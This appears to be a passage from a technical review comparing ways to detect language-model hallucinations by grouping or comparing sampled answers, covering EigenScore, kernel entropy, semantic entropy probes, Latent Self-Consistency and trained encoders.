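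Oh and Lee treat TruthfulQA as a long-answer task, but their prompt asks for only one or two sentences. Their maths problems produce longer answers, because the model writes out its reasoning first. On GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B is right 83.2 per cent of the time with a single answer, 91.5 with end-of-sequence states and 92.3 with trained tokens. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the figures are 39.4, 43.9 and 52.6. End-of-sequence states, which need no training, thus give about nine-tenths of the gain from trained tokens on GSM8K but only about a third on MATH.

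The model's answers to hard problems also differ more from one another, which leaves a smaller majority to find, so length may not be the main cause of that drop. With Llama3.3-70B, the gap between untrained and trained tokens on MATH is only 1.2 points.

Longer answers should still be harder to compare with either kind of vector. A final-token state has to represent more claims in the same number of entries. In an average over more tokens, one changed date or name makes less difference. Splitting a long answer into separate claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies, reduces both problems because each comparison then involves only a short text.

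### Attention values as an alternative

*LLM-based Embeddings* proposes replacing hidden states with attention values. In each layer, the model computes three vectors from every token's state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to get a weight for each, then takes the weighted sum of their values. A token's value is therefore the content it can pass on to later tokens.

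The paper starts from the idea that a sentence's meaning depends on the conditions under which it is true. Those conditions are hard to observe, so the paper instead uses the texts that could plausibly follow the sentence. A sentence influences later text through its attention values, so these should reflect its meaning better than a hidden state that mainly predicts one token. Substituting later text for truth conditions is debatable because style and topic also affect what comes next.

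The method, Value Aggregation, averages the values over an input's *T* tokens and over a chosen set of layers *S*:

$$V=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell\in S}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}v^{i,\ell}$$

Here *v*<sup>*i*,ℓ</sup> joins the values from all the attention heads, the parallel units within layer ℓ. The method needs no training or special prompt. Generation software usually keeps the values in memory because they are used to generate later tokens. In Qwen-3 8B, *v*<sup>*i*,ℓ</sup> has 1,024 entries, a quarter as many as the hidden state.

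The next table gives average scores on 14 text-embedding tasks and on the three of those tasks that compare sentence similarity with human ratings. The one-word prompt asks the model to express the sentence's meaning in one word.

| Vector | LLaMA-2 7B, all tasks | LLaMA-2 7B, similarity | Qwen-3 8B, all tasks | Qwen-3 8B, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token state, last layer | 33.1 | 53.1 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
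| Weighted average of states, last layer | 40.5 | 59.8 | 28.0 | 43.1 |
| Average of states, selected layers | 33.1 | 34.3 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Average of values, selected layers | 52.3 | 66.8 | 51.6 | 67.5 |
| Final-token state after a one-word prompt | 43.6 | 76.3 | 41.8 | 69.5 |

Values clearly perform better than hidden states when neither uses a prompt. Part of the gap may come from how the paper averages hidden states. The first token of an input often has an extremely large hidden state in the middle layers, which can dominate the average. Averaging only the answer's tokens would leave it out, so hidden states might do better on sampled answers than they do here.

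On sentence similarity, the task closest to recognising equivalent answers, the final token's state after the one-word prompt does better than values. The final token's state therefore seems able to represent a sentence's meaning when the next token depends on that meaning. Adding such a prompt after each sampled answer would require a short extra run of the model, but that run could reuse the keys and values already stored for the answer.

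The type of vector also matters less than one might conclude from the table. The paper tried weighting the values by the last token's attention, without a prompt, and the average over all tasks fell to 32.3 for LLaMA-2, compared with 52.0 for the one-word prompt. The last token's attention depends on what the model has to predict next, so using values doesn't remove the problem if that attention sets the weights.

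The 14 tasks compare separate texts, such as scientific papers or customer queries, which usually differ in subject. None uses several sampled answers to one question. Such answers share a subject and often an opening. The model computes the values at the shared opening tokens from identical hidden states, so those values are identical, and averaging values can hide a changed name just as averaging hidden states can. A direct test would save both kinds of vector for the same sampled answers, tune a threshold for grouping the answers with each kind, and compare the resulting groups with human labels.

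## Measuring spread or predicting disagreement without forming groups

Latent Semantic Clustering uses hidden states to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. Researchers also use hidden states to measure how spread out the answers are without grouping them, and to predict from a single answer, or from the question alone, whether further samples would disagree. All three approaches can produce an uncertainty score, and papers often compare them by AUROC in one table, but they give users different information.

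Of the ten answers about the capital of Australia, six are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne. Grouping them gives the majority answer, the alternatives and how common each one is. A search program can also use the groups to identify duplicate candidates. A measure of spread turns the ten vectors into one number, such as −1.91. If that number is higher than another question's, the Australia question should be checked more, but you can't tell from the number how many meanings there are or which is the most common. A predictor needs only one answer. If the model writes "Sydney", the predictor might put the chance of strong disagreement at 0.8, but its output doesn't show that most other samples would have been Canberra.

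### How EigenScore works

Chen and colleagues compute EigenScore from *K* sampled answers in four steps.

1. They take each answer's final-token state from the middle layer, a vector with *d* entries.
2. From every entry of a vector, they subtract the average of that vector's own entries.
3. They fill a *K* × *K* matrix Σ with the dot products of all pairs of the resulting vectors.
4. They add a small constant α, set to 0.001, to each diagonal entry, find the eigenvalues λ<sub>*i*</sub> of the new matrix, and average their logarithms.

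$$E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

Suppose three vectors have length 1 after the second step and every pair has a cosine of *c*. One eigenvalue is then 1 + 2*c* + α and the other two are 1 − *c* + α. At a cosine of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 2.981, 0.011 and 0.011, and the score is −2.64 with natural logarithms. At a cosine of 0.5, they are 2.001, 0.501 and 0.501, and the score is −0.23. The small eigenvalues cause almost all the change, because they grow about 46-fold while the largest falls by a third.

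The constant α prevents the score from falling to minus infinity when two answers are identical. Two samples with the same tokens after the same prompt have the same hidden state, so each repeat of an earlier string produces an eigenvalue of exactly 0.001. In Chen and colleagues' printed examples, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 matches the number of different strings among the answers. EigenScore therefore partly counts distinct wordings, although two wordings with very similar states add little to it.

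In one of these examples, the question is when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin. Nine of the ten answers mean 1969 and one means 1965, but there are six different wordings, two of them much longer than the rest. EigenScore is −1.59, above the cut-off of −1.74, so the method flags the answer. This counts as a success because the reference answer is "from 1967 onwards". But grouping by meaning would give a discrete semantic entropy of only 0.33 nats, so the flag may be due more to varied wording than to doubt about the year.

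In another example, the model correctly answers "britain", and the other samples include "england" and "great britain". EigenScore is low enough to pass this answer, while lexical similarity wrongly flags it, so the states of the three names must be fairly close together. Like any measure of agreement, EigenScore can't distinguish a repeated right answer from a repeated wrong one. The model repeats "electors" correctly for one question and "the detroit red wings" incorrectly for another, and both get −2.63. These published scores use base-10 logarithms, so they aren't comparable with the −2.64 above.

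Differences in wording can also make EigenScore rank two questions in the wrong order of uncertainty. For example, four answers to one question might be paraphrases whose cosines are all 0.85. Of four answers to another question, two might share one meaning and two another, with cosines of 0.95 between answers that share a meaning and 0.9 between answers that don't. For vectors of length 1, EigenScore in natural logarithms is −1.10 for the first question and −1.63 for the second, so the question whose answers all mean the same thing is scored as more uncertain.

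### Whether EigenScore is an entropy

Chen and colleagues justify EigenScore as a differential entropy, which extends entropy to continuous variables. For a Gaussian vector with *d* entries and covariance matrix *C*, it is

$$H=\frac{1}{2}\log\det C+\frac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi+1)$$

To apply this to sampled answers, one would treat each answer's state as a random draw, subtract the average state across answers, and compute a *d* × *d* covariance matrix. EigenScore instead subtracts the average of each vector's entries from that vector, so the part shared by all the answers remains.

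Dividing the *K* × *K* matrix by *d* gives the covariance matrix obtained by treating the *d* entries as the draws and the *K* answers as the variables. Apart from α and some constants, EigenScore therefore measures the entropy, under a Gaussian assumption, of the values that the *K* answers take at a randomly chosen entry. This differs from the entropy of the model's distribution over answers, but it is still a sensible measure of agreement because it is low when the states resemble each other.

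The entropy that Chen and colleagues describe can't be computed directly from only ten sampled answers. Ten answers centred on their average vary in at most nine directions, so their covariance matrix, which has thousands of rows, has a determinant of 0.

For vectors of equal length, the choice of centring makes little practical difference. In the three-vector example, subtracting the average answer reduces the largest eigenvalue to 0.001 and leaves the other two unchanged. The scores become −5.31 and −2.76, so the gap between them grows from 2.41 to 2.55. The choice could matter more when state vectors are longer for some questions than for others, because lengthening the part that all the answers share raises EigenScore even though the answers are no further apart.

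EigenScore is easier to interpret as a volume. Before adding α, the determinant equals the squared volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the *K* vectors. For the three unit vectors, the volume is 0.017 when the cosine between each pair is 0.99, and 0.71 when it is 0.5. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) interprets EigenScore this way, as does *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) for a related score computed over the tokens of a single text.

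### EigenScore's results in 2024 and 2026

EigenScore did well against simple alternatives in 2024. The table shows AUROC with LLaMA-7B. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer.

| Dataset | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| SQuAD | 0.815 | 0.749 | 0.575 |
| Natural Questions | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.740 |
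| TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.826 | 0.836 |

The lead is largest on CoQA and SQuAD, where the model answers from a given passage and the reference answers are longer. It disappears on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words and comparing strings already works.

Part of EigenScore's lead comes from clipping extreme activations, which Chen and colleagues applied to EigenScore but not to its competitors in this comparison. Without clipping, EigenScore falls to 0.793 on CoQA. Lexical similarity rises to 0.766 when it also uses clipping, which cuts EigenScore's lead over it from 0.056 to 0.038. Lexical similarity depends only on the text, so clipping must have changed the answers that the model sampled. Clipping probably helped EigenScore by changing the answers too, since clipping a late layer can't alter the middle-layer state of a fixed text.

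EigenScore fares worse in OpenHalDet, the 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues. Averaged over all 17 datasets, it scores 0.609 to 0.651 on the four main models, compared with 0.609 to 0.692 for lexical similarity. It trails lexical similarity on all four, as it does on question answering alone, though the two are practically tied overall on Qwen3-8B. EigenScore is close to guessing on summaries, at 0.50 to 0.54. It does better on code, where it beats lexical similarity on three of the four models.

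Even the weak results may overstate how well the detectors work. Li and colleagues use a rule to set the direction of each detector's score, and no AUROC in their main results is below 0.5. If the rule reverses scores that point the wrong way, a detector that ranks right answers as more uncertain than wrong ones would still appear slightly better than chance.

However, the benchmark changes EigenScore's layer, token and number of samples, so it is better evidence about the software's defaults than about the original method. Its five samples may be too few, since Chen and colleagues found that performance improved up to about 15. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses ten samples and the final token, but it also uses the last layer, as the benchmark does.

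### Graded similarity graphs

Another way to avoid forming groups is to keep the pairwise similarities as a weighted graph and compute an uncertainty score from the whole graph. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe two models answering a question about the founders of probability theory. Each model's answers form three groups, with the same probabilities for both models, so their semantic entropy is equal. But one model's groups are much closer in meaning, and Nikitin and colleagues argue that its uncertainty should be lower.

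Their method links each pair of answers with a weight *W* based on NLI scores and computes the Laplacian *L* = *D* − *W*, where *D* holds each answer's total weight. It then converts the graph into a kernel, a matrix of similarities with no negative eigenvalues. One option is the heat kernel:

$$K_t=e^{-tL}$$

Here *t* controls how far similarity spreads along the links. After rescaling the kernel so that its diagonal adds up to 1, the method computes its von Neumann entropy from the eigenvalues:

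$$VNE=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

For three answers with *t* = 1, the entropy is 0.37 nats if every link has a weight of 0.99 and 0.83 nats if every weight is 0.5. With no links it is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers. The user has to choose *t*. At *t* = 5, the entropy for weights of 0.5 falls to about 0.01 nats, as if the answers agreed. Nikitin and colleagues suggest choosing *t* on validation data, or plotting entropy for increasingly dense graphs and avoiding values of *t* at which the entropy falls to near zero too early.

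Semantic entropy is a special case of this measure. Suppose the kernel has one block for each meaning and zeros elsewhere, and every entry in a block equals the meaning's probability divided by the number of answers with that meaning. Each block then has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the meaning's probability. For the answers about Australia, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the measure equals their semantic entropy of 0.90 nats.

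Von Neumann entropy is also less sensitive to small differences than EigenScore. It multiplies each eigenvalue's logarithm by the eigenvalue itself, so directions with very little variation add little to the total, whereas EigenScore weights all the logarithms equally.

Graded similarity suits answers that differ in unimportant detail. "1998" and "1 October 1998" can add a little uncertainty without counting as two separate meanings. But high similarity can hide an important disagreement. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D are closely related drug targets with nearly identical names, so a graded score may rate a model that alternates between them as almost certain. Semantic entropy would count two meanings, provided that the judge separated them.

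Lee and colleagues tested whether hidden states can provide the weights for such graphs. They replaced the NLI scores in four methods with cosine similarities between hidden states, using Llama3-8B-Instruct on biomedical questions from BioASQ. The table gives the results for the original NLI versions.

| Method | What it computes from the graph | AUROC with NLI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deg | Each answer's total similarity to the others | 0.774 |
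| EigV | A soft count of meanings, from the Laplacian's eigenvalues | 0.565 |
| ECC | Average distance from the centre, in coordinates taken from the eigenvectors | 0.824 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Von Neumann entropy of a kernel | 0.836 |

Lee and colleagues report that the cosines improved both AUROC and AUARC, but they show the gains in a bar chart without exact values. Their result suggests that the cosines contain useful graded information, apart from any benefit of spectral clustering and k-means. However, EigV's baseline is very weak. Kernel Language Entropy does far better with NLI scores from the same experiment, so the weakness probably comes from how EigV uses the scores or how Lee and colleagues set it up. The improvements to ECC and Kernel Language Entropy are more convincing, though they come from one model and one dataset.

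### Semantic entropy probes

EigenScore and graded graphs built from hidden states don't need an NLI model, but they still need several sampled answers. In Li and colleagues' timing tests with Llama-3.2-3B, processing 100 examples took 444 seconds with semantic entropy, 434 with EigenScore, and 4.5 with perplexity, which needs no extra answers. Sampling accounts for nearly all the time taken by the two slower methods.

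Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from one hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high. Once the probe is trained, using it doesn't require sampling several answers.

1. For each training question, the model writes one answer by always choosing the most probable token, and the software saves a hidden state.
2. The model samples ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and an external judge groups them by meaning.
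3. The program computes discrete semantic entropy and labels it high or low. It places the cut-off where it makes the entropies within each class as similar as possible.
4. A logistic regression learns weights *w* and a constant *b* that predict the label from the saved state *h*:

$$P(\text{high entropy})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A trained probe needs only one answer per question, whereas Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. Training the probe requires no reference answers, but it does require sampling and grouping answers, so the computation is saved by reusing the probe on new questions. With 2,000 training questions, the model has to write 20,000 extra answers, as many as semantic entropy would need for 2,000 live questions. The external judge's mistakes also affect the labels the probe learns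 from.

The probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A user could therefore decide before generating a reply to sample more answers or decline the question.

A probe that reads the hidden state before the answer can't group answers, because all ten samples for a question start from the same prompt and therefore the same hidden state, whether they go on to name Canberra or Sydney. A probe that reads the end of an answer can give those two answers different scores, but it can't group them either, because each score estimates how much the samples vary, and two answers with equal scores may contradict each other. Giving the probe a second answer wouldn't help, because it has no term that compares two states.

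Kossen and colleagues checked whether the probe responds to uncertainty or recognises types of question. They gave Llama-2-7B a supporting passage for each TriviaQA question, which raised the model's accuracy from 26 to 78 per cent and cut average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training prompts had included no passages. On BioASQ, however, probes scored very highly even in early layers, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to the dataset's many yes-or-no questions. These questions allow few different meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising the format.

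### How well probes transfer to new questions

The natural alternative to the entropy probe for flagging wrong answers is an accuracy probe, a classifier of the same form trained on whether answers are right. The two probes do about equally well on questions from the training datasets. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probe's AUROC ranged from 0.020 below the accuracy probe's to 0.028 above it.

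The entropy probe did better than accuracy probes on datasets not used in training. According to their figure caption, Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on three of their four question-answering datasets and tested it on the fourth, but their main text describes the split the other way round. The table shows the entropy probe's average lead, with its standard error.

| Model | Answers | Lead in AUROC points |
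|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Full sentence | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Full sentence | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Uncertainty may be easier to read from hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model and on noisy labels. Accuracy probes may also learn shortcuts that don't help elsewhere, such as recognising a subject on which the model often fails. On new datasets, sampling the answers and computing semantic entropy still detected errors better than the probe did.

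The tests cover a fairly narrow kind of transfer. All four datasets contain factual questions, and each probe is tested only on the model whose hidden states it was trained on. A different model has different hidden states, so it needs its own probe.

OpenHalDet includes a method named SEP after these entropy probes, with overall AUROCs from 0.622 to 0.778 on the four main models. But Li and colleagues describe training it to predict whether answers are correct instead of their semantic entropy, which makes it an accuracy probe. They also train and test it on separate parts of the same dataset. Its scores therefore don't show whether entropy probes transfer to newer models or other tasks.

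A program could combine the two methods by running the probe on every question, then sampling and grouping answers only where the probe predicts disagreement. With ten extra answers per question, if the probe flags 20 questions out of 100, the model writes 200 extra answers instead of 1,000, and the user still sees the competing answers for the flagged questions. The probe may still fail to flag a question on which the samples would have disagreed.

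## Training a representation to mark equivalence

Training on examples of answers that agree and answers that don't can move the representations of equivalent answers closer together and push the others apart. An entropy probe also learns from labels, but it never compares two answers. Oh and Lee apply this training inside the model that writes the answers, while Hoche and colleagues apply it in a separate sentence encoder. Comparing the two approaches helps show how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from access to the model's hidden states.

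### Six trained tokens after each answer

Latent Self-Consistency adds six new tokens, called summary tokens, to the model's vocabulary. It works as follows.

1. The model samples ten answers to a question.
2. After each answer's end-of-sequence token, the software appends the six summary tokens and runs the model on them.
3. It averages their six final-layer hidden states and scales the result to length 1, which gives one vector *z* per answer.
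4. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors and selects the answer that is most similar to the others.

The summary tokens can use the attention keys and values that the model has already stored for the question and answer, so each answer requires processing only six more tokens. Training changes only the input vectors of these six tokens, which amount to 24,576 numbers in a model with 8 billion parameters. The original weights stay fixed, so the model writes the same answers as before.

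The training procedure minimises a supervised contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/T)}$$

Here *N* is the number of answers in a batch, *P*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of other answers with the same conclusion as answer *i*, and *T* is 0.07. The loss is low when an answer is much closer to those that share its conclusion than to the rest. Suppose an answer is compared with one that shares its conclusion, at a cosine of 0.9, and one that doesn't, at 0.8. Because *T* is small, the difference of 0.1 makes the first term 4.2 times as large as the second, and the loss for this answer is 0.21. If the second cosine falls to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.003.

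Each batch holds about ten answers to a single question. These answers share a topic, so training the tokens to detect the topic can't reduce the loss.

To avoid labeling answers by hand, Oh and Lee tell a model to end each response with a marked final answer, which a program uses as the label. Half of the data is short answers to questions from GSM8K, MATH and TriviaQA, and the other half is explanations for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The program deletes the final sentence of each explanation, so the conclusion represented in the summary tokens has to be inferred from the reasoning. It also drops answers that match no other answer and limits each label to at most half of a question's group.

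This leaves 2,670 groups for the Llama models and 1,520 for Qwen, which has fewer because its answers more often agreed too much to pass the filter. The labels record whether answers agree, regardless of whether they are correct, so two responses that make the same mistake count as equivalent, as semantic clustering requires.

The trained summary tokens seem to restate an answer's conclusion. Oh and Lee passed the tokens' final-layer states through the model's output layer to see which words they predict. After a worked solution to a problem about selling hair clips, the fourth and fifth tokens predict the correct total, 72, with a probability of almost 1. After an explanation of why eating watermelon seeds is harmless, the sixth token mostly predicts "no". These are selected examples, but they fit the earlier finding that a final-token state reflects meaning better after a prompt asking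 for the meaning in one word, and the summary tokens act like a learned version of that prompt.

An answer with several parts is harder to condense. One response says that chameleons change colour for camouflage, communication and temperature regulation. The third token predicts the start of "camouflage", and the last three all favour the start of "regulation".

### Selecting an answer without forming groups

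Oh and Lee score each answer by its similarity *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> to the others:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(S_{ij}/0.5)$$

The exponential gives extra weight to close neighbours. Suppose six of ten answers are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is "Canberra or Sydney". The cosine similarity is 0.9 between two answers that give the same city, 0.2 between a Canberra answer and a Sydney answer, and 0.65 between the "Canberra or Sydney" answer and each of the others. By plain average similarity, the "Canberra or Sydney" answer scores highest, with 0.650 against 0.639 for each Canberra answer. With the exponential, each Canberra answer scores 4.27 and the "Canberra or Sydney" answer scores 3.67.

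An optional step, Dynamic Top-K, estimates the size of the majority. For each number *K*, the program finds the answer with the highest average similarity to its *K* nearest neighbours. It then finds where that average drops most as *K* grows. In the example without an undecided answer, the average stays at 0.9 up to five neighbours and falls to 0.78 at six, so the program takes an answer and its five nearest neighbours as the majority.

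This is close to grouping, but it leaves the remaining answers unsorted. It can also fail when the boundary is unclear. With 20 answers per question on TruthfulQA, the version with this step selected a majority answer 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for the simpler rule.

### Agreement with the majority, and accuracy

The next table shows how often each method selected an answer with the most common conclusion, averaged over three models. The short answers come from four datasets and the long ones from three.

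| How the answer is chosen | Short answers (%) | Long answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| By weighted word overlap | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| By the model, after reading all ten | 88.2 | 79.6 |
| Latent Self-Consistency | 97.8 | 92.4 |

Random choice scores high because the majority often includes most of the answers. Latent Self-Consistency still misses 85 per cent less often than random choice on short answers and 68 per cent less often on long ones.

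All four short-answer datasets also supplied training questions, but none of the long-answer datasets did, so the result on long answers is better evidence that the tokens work on new tasks. However, that result depends on GPT-4.1, which sorted the ten answers by meaning and then judged whether the selected one belonged to the largest group. Oh and Lee report no human check of those judgments.

For short answers, the majority answer was the most common exact string. This can penalise a method that judges meaning well. If four answers say "Sydney", three say "Canberra" and three say "Canberra, Australia", string matching makes Sydney the majority, although six answers name Canberra.

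String matching is also competitive on accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on six short-answer datasets. Exact-match voting selects the most frequent string.

| Model | One answer | Exact-match voting | Latent Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.6 |

Oh and Lee's figures don't support their claim that their method consistently beats exact-match voting on maths. With the Llama models, the method leads by at most 0.1 points on GSM8K and MATH. With Qwen3-8B, it ties on GSM8K and trails by 0.8 points on MATH. Trained vectors add almost nothing when a program can extract a final answer and compare it as a string. They are useful for explanations, code and other text with no such answer to extract.

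Even there, finding the majority answer more often doesn't guarantee better answers. On TruthfulQA with Llama3.1-8B, Latent Self-Consistency found the majority answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent when the model read all ten answers and selected one. Yet the model's selections were true slightly more often, at 44.2 per cent against 43.5. The questions invite common misconceptions, so the most common answer is often wrong.

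### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues instead train a separate model to judge equivalence. They argue that researchers have put too much effort into aggregators, which summarise pairwise comparisons, and too little into the operators that make those comparisons. Their operator is a sentence encoder that takes the question and one answer together as input and averages the token vectors into one vector.

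For training data, they sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions from Natural Questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong. For 1,720 of the questions, there were at least two right answers and one wrong one. From these the program draws triplets: a right answer *a*, another right answer *p*, and a wrong answer *n* to the same question. The loss for each triplet is

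$$\mathcal{L}=\max\left(0,\ \cos(a,n)-\cos(a,p)+0.2\right)$$

It reaches 0 once *a* is closer to the other right answer than to the wrong one by at least 0.2.

The method assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. This fails for "Name a continent on Earth", where "Asia" and "Africa" are both right. The program also never pairs wrong answers with each other, so training doesn't directly teach the encoder to separate Sydney from Melbourne, or to group two answers that both mean Sydney. Oh and Lee's labels cover both cases if each wrong answer occurs more than once.

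Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder learns equivalence in general. Their example is two sentences that wrongly name Madrid as the capital of France. The encoder gives them a similarity of 0.980, almost the same as the 0.975 for the matching pair about Paris. But the sentences differ only in word order, and the example doesn't include two different wrong answers.

They also tested how well existing judges and their own encoder recognise when two answers state the same fact. To create contradictory pairs, they had a language model change only the key fact in a correct answer, for instance replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The table gives average scores, which are cosine similarities for the encoders and entailment probabilities for the NLI model.

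| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Encoder before training | NLI model | Encoder after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and copy with a changed fact | No | 0.91 | not reported | 0.45 |
| Shortest and longest correct answer | Yes | not reported | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Before training, the encoder gives contradictory answers a much higher average score than a sentence and a bare name that state the same fact, so no threshold could handle both kinds of pair well. Training reverses this order. For contradictory answers with a shared ending, the trained encoder's average is 0.35, compared with 0.87 for the language model's hidden states. The gap between 0.45 and 0.57 is still narrow, and many individual pairs could fall on the wrong side of a threshold. The test questions also come from the same collection as the training questions.

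The NLI results weaken *KA2L*'s case for grouping answers with an NLI model instead of hidden states. An average of 0.29 for correct answers of different lengths suggests that NLI models, like hidden states, are sensitive to form.

### What the training adds

Hoche and colleagues put their encoder into seven existing uncertainty methods and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset. AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 cases. Average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy and from 0.677 to 0.756 for Kernel Language Entropy with a heat kernel.

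The 126 cases aren't independent tests, because they reuse the same sampled answers and two of the seven methods share one trained counterpart. Three of the six failures occurred with Kernel Language Entropy on one image dataset. The other three occurred on HotpotQA, where a score that weights the uncertainty of individual tokens in a single answer got worse with every model.

Some of the original methods were also weak. On WebQuestions, semantic entropy with an NLI model scored 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on the length or form of the answers, and the NLI model may have treated many equivalent answers as different. Short, uniform answers would leave less room for improvement.

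Their ablations remove or change one part of the training at a time to show which parts matter. All these scores come from an eigenvalue-based measure of spread, averaged over the 18 combinations.

| Encoder | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.679 |
| Trained on equivalent pairs only | 0.650 |
| With wrong answers to other questions as negatives | 0.705 |
| With wrong answers to the same question as negatives | 0.759 |
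| The same, but without the question in the input | 0.742 |

Training the encoder only to pull equivalent answers together is harmful, probably because nothing stops it from making all answers similar. Adding negatives from other questions helps a little, but the encoder can often separate those by topic. Most of the gain comes from using wrong answers to the same question as negatives, since these often differ from the correct answer only in the key fact. Oh and Lee's batches also include such negatives.

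Including the question matters less. It improved the result in all 18 combinations, but by only 0.017 on average. One likely reason is that free-form answers often repeat the question, as in "The capital of France is Paris." Lee and colleagues' maths sub-questions don't repeat the problem, and including the problem helped the language models far more.

When token vectors are averaged, the words that two answers share can hide the one that differs. Training also reduces this problem. A token with a longer vector contributes more to the encoder's average, and in 232 correct answers to TriviaQA questions, the token with the longest vector fell within the key fact 72 per cent of the time. A random token would do so 3.9 per cent of the time. The encoder learned this emphasis from comparisons of whole answers.

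A trained encoder still needs a threshold to form groups. Hoche and colleagues set theirs at 0.5. For discrete semantic entropy, average AUROC ranged from 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7, the highest threshold they tried. They didn't compare the groups with human labels, so the gains show better detection of wrong answers and only indirectly suggest better groups.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a small classifier trained on 1,000 pairs of responses labelled by people. Its labels matched human labels on 78 per cent of 100 new pairs, a higher rate than GPT-4o or o1-mini achieved when prompted to judge them. With so few test pairs, the standard error is about 4 points. The classifier takes both responses as a single input, so it has to run once for every pair.

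### Training or internal access?

Latent Self-Consistency combines training with access to the model's hidden states, so its success alone doesn't show which of them matters. Two of Oh and Lee's tests help separate them. One compares the method with untrained end-of-sequence states. The other replaces the summary tokens with a separate sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, tested before and after training with the same contrastive loss. These are the accuracies with Llama3.1-8B.

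| Source of the vectors | MATH, untrained | MATH, trained | TriviaQA, untrained | TriviaQA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model | 43.9 | 52.6 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Separate sentence encoder | 43.9 | 50.4 | 71.8 | 74.4 |

On MATH, the answering model's hidden states and the encoder perform equally well before training. Training adds 8.7 points for the answering model and 6.5 for the encoder. On TriviaQA, the answering model's hidden states lead by 1.2 points before training, but the encoder is slightly ahead afterward. Training thus accounts for most of the improvement on MATH, and access to the hidden states adds at most a couple of points.

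The remaining gap of 2.2 points on MATH may have other causes. The encoder received only the answer, whereas the summary tokens could also draw on the question. By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 cuts off its input after 384 word pieces, so if the test kept that setting, the encoder may not have received the final answer in some long solutions. On the other hand, the untrained internal vectors come from the last layer, and a better layer could have raised their scores. The table covers only one model, and the same training didn't help the encoder on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where it scored 56.7 both before and after.

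Hoche and colleagues include no trained version of internal states in their comparison. They read those states only at the last layer and describe the result as the weakest performance in their table, but it is not the weakest by the table's averages. The next table splits those averages into the three text datasets and the three datasets of questions about images.

| Operator | Aggregator | Text | Images | All |
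|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| NLI model | Kernel Language Entropy (heat) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Last-layer hidden states | Entropy of eigenvalues | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Sentence encoder, before training | Entropy of eigenvalues | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sentence encoder, after training | Entropy of eigenvalues | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Hidden states have a low overall average largely because of their results with the vision-language models. They come last among these operators on each image dataset, but on all three text datasets they beat semantic entropy with an NLI model, and on HotpotQA and WebQuestions they also beat the untrained encoder.

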